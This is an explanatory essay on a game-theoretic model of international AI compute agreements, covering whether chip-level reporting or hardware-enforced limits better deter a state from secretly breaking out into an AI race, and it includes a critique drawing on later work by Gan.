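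Under an attestation-only deal, the flaw lets Beijing's chips send false reports. Beijing gains 30 days, enough for about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Washington's chips have no restrictions, so Washington can respond on the day it finds out.

If the chips themselves enforce the limit, Washington has to release its own chips from that limit before it can respond. If that takes another 90 days, Beijing's head start grows to 120 days and about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Beijing can block the release if changing the rules requires both countries' signatures, and the release is impossible even with both signatures if the rule is fixed in the circuits.

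Aarne and Petrie think that this possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to many important states. The danger depends on the kind of flaw. If technicians had to open each device by hand and could manage 100 a day, 20,000 chips would take 200 days, and someone might reveal the work in that time. A flaw in shared firmware might free every chip in the country from the rules overnight.

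Each state could keep an emergency release for its own chips, designed so that its rival would immediately see any use of it. This would protect the honest side, but it would also let either government leave the deal whenever it liked, so the deal would once again depend on reports and the threat of a response.

### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a state would keep to an agreement. Two states both comply at first. Either can break out in secret, and once the other finds out, both race to build the most powerful AI. The model has four quantities:

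- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, so 1.5 means that winning is worth one and a half times as much as cooperating.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the state that breaks out first wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

A state that loses gets nothing, just as it would in a catastrophe. The first to break out can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Cooperation holds if this is less than the 1 that each state gets by complying:

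U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is more than 0.74 (1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9)). If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, and a small head start might be enough to make it worthwhile.

At some level of risk, breaking out doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win the race if both sides survive. Setting P(W|D) to 1 gives U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, and rearranging gives

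P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Aarne and Petrie mistakenly give this threshold as 1/U(W). Both formulas give 50% when winning is worth 2, but when it is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and theirs is 67%. The error matters more when the prize is large. If winning is worth 4, the correct threshold is 75%, but by their formula nobody would cheat once the risk passed 25%. At a risk of 50%, a state certain of winning the race would still expect 4 × 0.5 = 2 from cheating, twice the value of cooperating.

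| Value of winning | Highest safe P(W\|D), 10% risk | Highest safe P(W\|D), 30% risk | Risk above which breaking out never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 80% |

When winning is worth 3 or more, both safe levels are below one half. A state would then break out with only an even chance of winning.

The choice of 1.5 as the value of winning is therefore crucial. Aarne and Petrie treat it as a compromise between two kinds of state. Winning is worth little more than 1 to a state that mostly wants to keep what it has, but could be worth 2 to 10 to a state that values every extra resource equally. They base the 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The model does not show what a particular government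 believes.

The same arithmetic applies to joining the deal. With winning worth 1.5 and a 10% risk, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing, and so would stay out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions. In this example, they would have to be worth a little more than 8% of the value of cooperation. A perceived risk of just over 17% would also be enough to change the leader's mind.

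### Reports or binding rules?

Aarne and Petrie expect reports alone to be more stable than binding rules in most cases, even though binding rules physically stop most violations. With reports alone, both sides can leave at once, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning close to one half. Under binding rules, a secret bypass could raise that chance much further.

If a government's chance of winning were 0.55 under reports, breaking out would be worth 1.35 × 0.55 = 0.74, less than cooperation, so it would keep the deal. If the same government's chance were 0.80 under binding rules, breaking out would be worth 1.08, more than cooperation, and it would break the deal.

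This comparison leaves out the difficulty of finding a bypass. Suppose a failed attempt is always detected and starts a race with even odds, worth 1.35 × 0.5 = 0.675. A state would then need more than an 80% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. But if failed attempts usually stayed secret, a state could keep trying at little risk. Binding rules therefore require inspectors who look for attempts to defeat the hardware, even if the chips never report what they are running.

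Aarne and Petrie make one exception, for a breach that could give a state a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, within hours. Reports would then come too late for the rival to react. In 2025, they did not consider such a breach particularly plausible. In the invented case, a million chips could perform only about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in six hours, just short of the treaty's limit.

Running a model takes less preparation than training one. A state that had kept a banned model from before the treaty could immediately start running it on a million chips, and a limit on training would not prevent this. Whether it would be decisive depends on what the model could do in a few hours.

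### How far to trust the model

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing a race to another country is probably better than nuclear war or a takeover by AI. Cheating is more tempting when losing is less bad, so if losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the highest safe chance of winning in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

The model also treats the first defector's chance of winning as fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more computing power.

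The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, even though neither side has broken a rule. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries would pay. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to nearly 32 months. A rival that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the trend is a serious problem for any long pause that lets fleets grow.

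Gan also questions whether greater danger makes an agreement safer. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher risk of catastrophe always makes breaking out less attractive. But they assume that the other side will respond by racing, which is plausible only because a state that loses gets nothing and so has nothing to protect.

In Gan's version, a state that stays out of the race may still survive and keep much of what it values. If a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let its rival go ahead than race too. The rival could work this out in advance, so even perfect monitoring would not deter it. The leader's threat to join the race would become believable only after about six months of joint safety research had made a race survivable enough.

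This weakness applies especially to reports, because they depend on somebody being willing to respond. A limit built into the chips works without a threat, so binding rules may be more stable when the risk is very high.

The basic calculation also omits fear. It covers only whether a state would leave while its rival stayed, but a state may leave because it expects its rival to leave first. In the main example, a state that leaves first has a 0.70 chance of winning, and the odds are even if both leave together.

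| | Rival stays | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0.41 |
| Leave | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Staying in the agreement is slightly better than leaving if the rival stays, and much worse if the rival leaves. A 17% chance that the rival is about to leave is enough to make leaving the better choice. If the first to leave had only a 55% chance of winning, that threshold would be 79%. Quick detection therefore makes cheating less rewarding and makes an honest state less worried that its rival will leave first.

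Beijing's response to the 20,000 missing chips could depend on how much it already suspected Washington. Suppose it had thought there was a 10% chance that Washington was preparing to break out of the agreement, in which case this many chips would certainly go missing. Suppose it also thought that an honest Washington would have a 5% chance of losing that many. The loss then raises Beijing's estimate that Washington is preparing to break out to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69%. At that estimate, Beijing would stay in the agreement if going first gave it a 55% chance of winning, but would leave if the chance were 70%.

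Governments have options short of leaving the agreement. Beijing could demand access to suspicious buildings, or respond by taking 20,000 of its own chips out of the scheme. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust, and an innocent state under suspicion could do the same. If the missing chips carried 7-day licences that nobody could forge, Beijing could refuse to renew them. The chips would stop working within a week, so Beijing would not have to decide whether to believe Washington.
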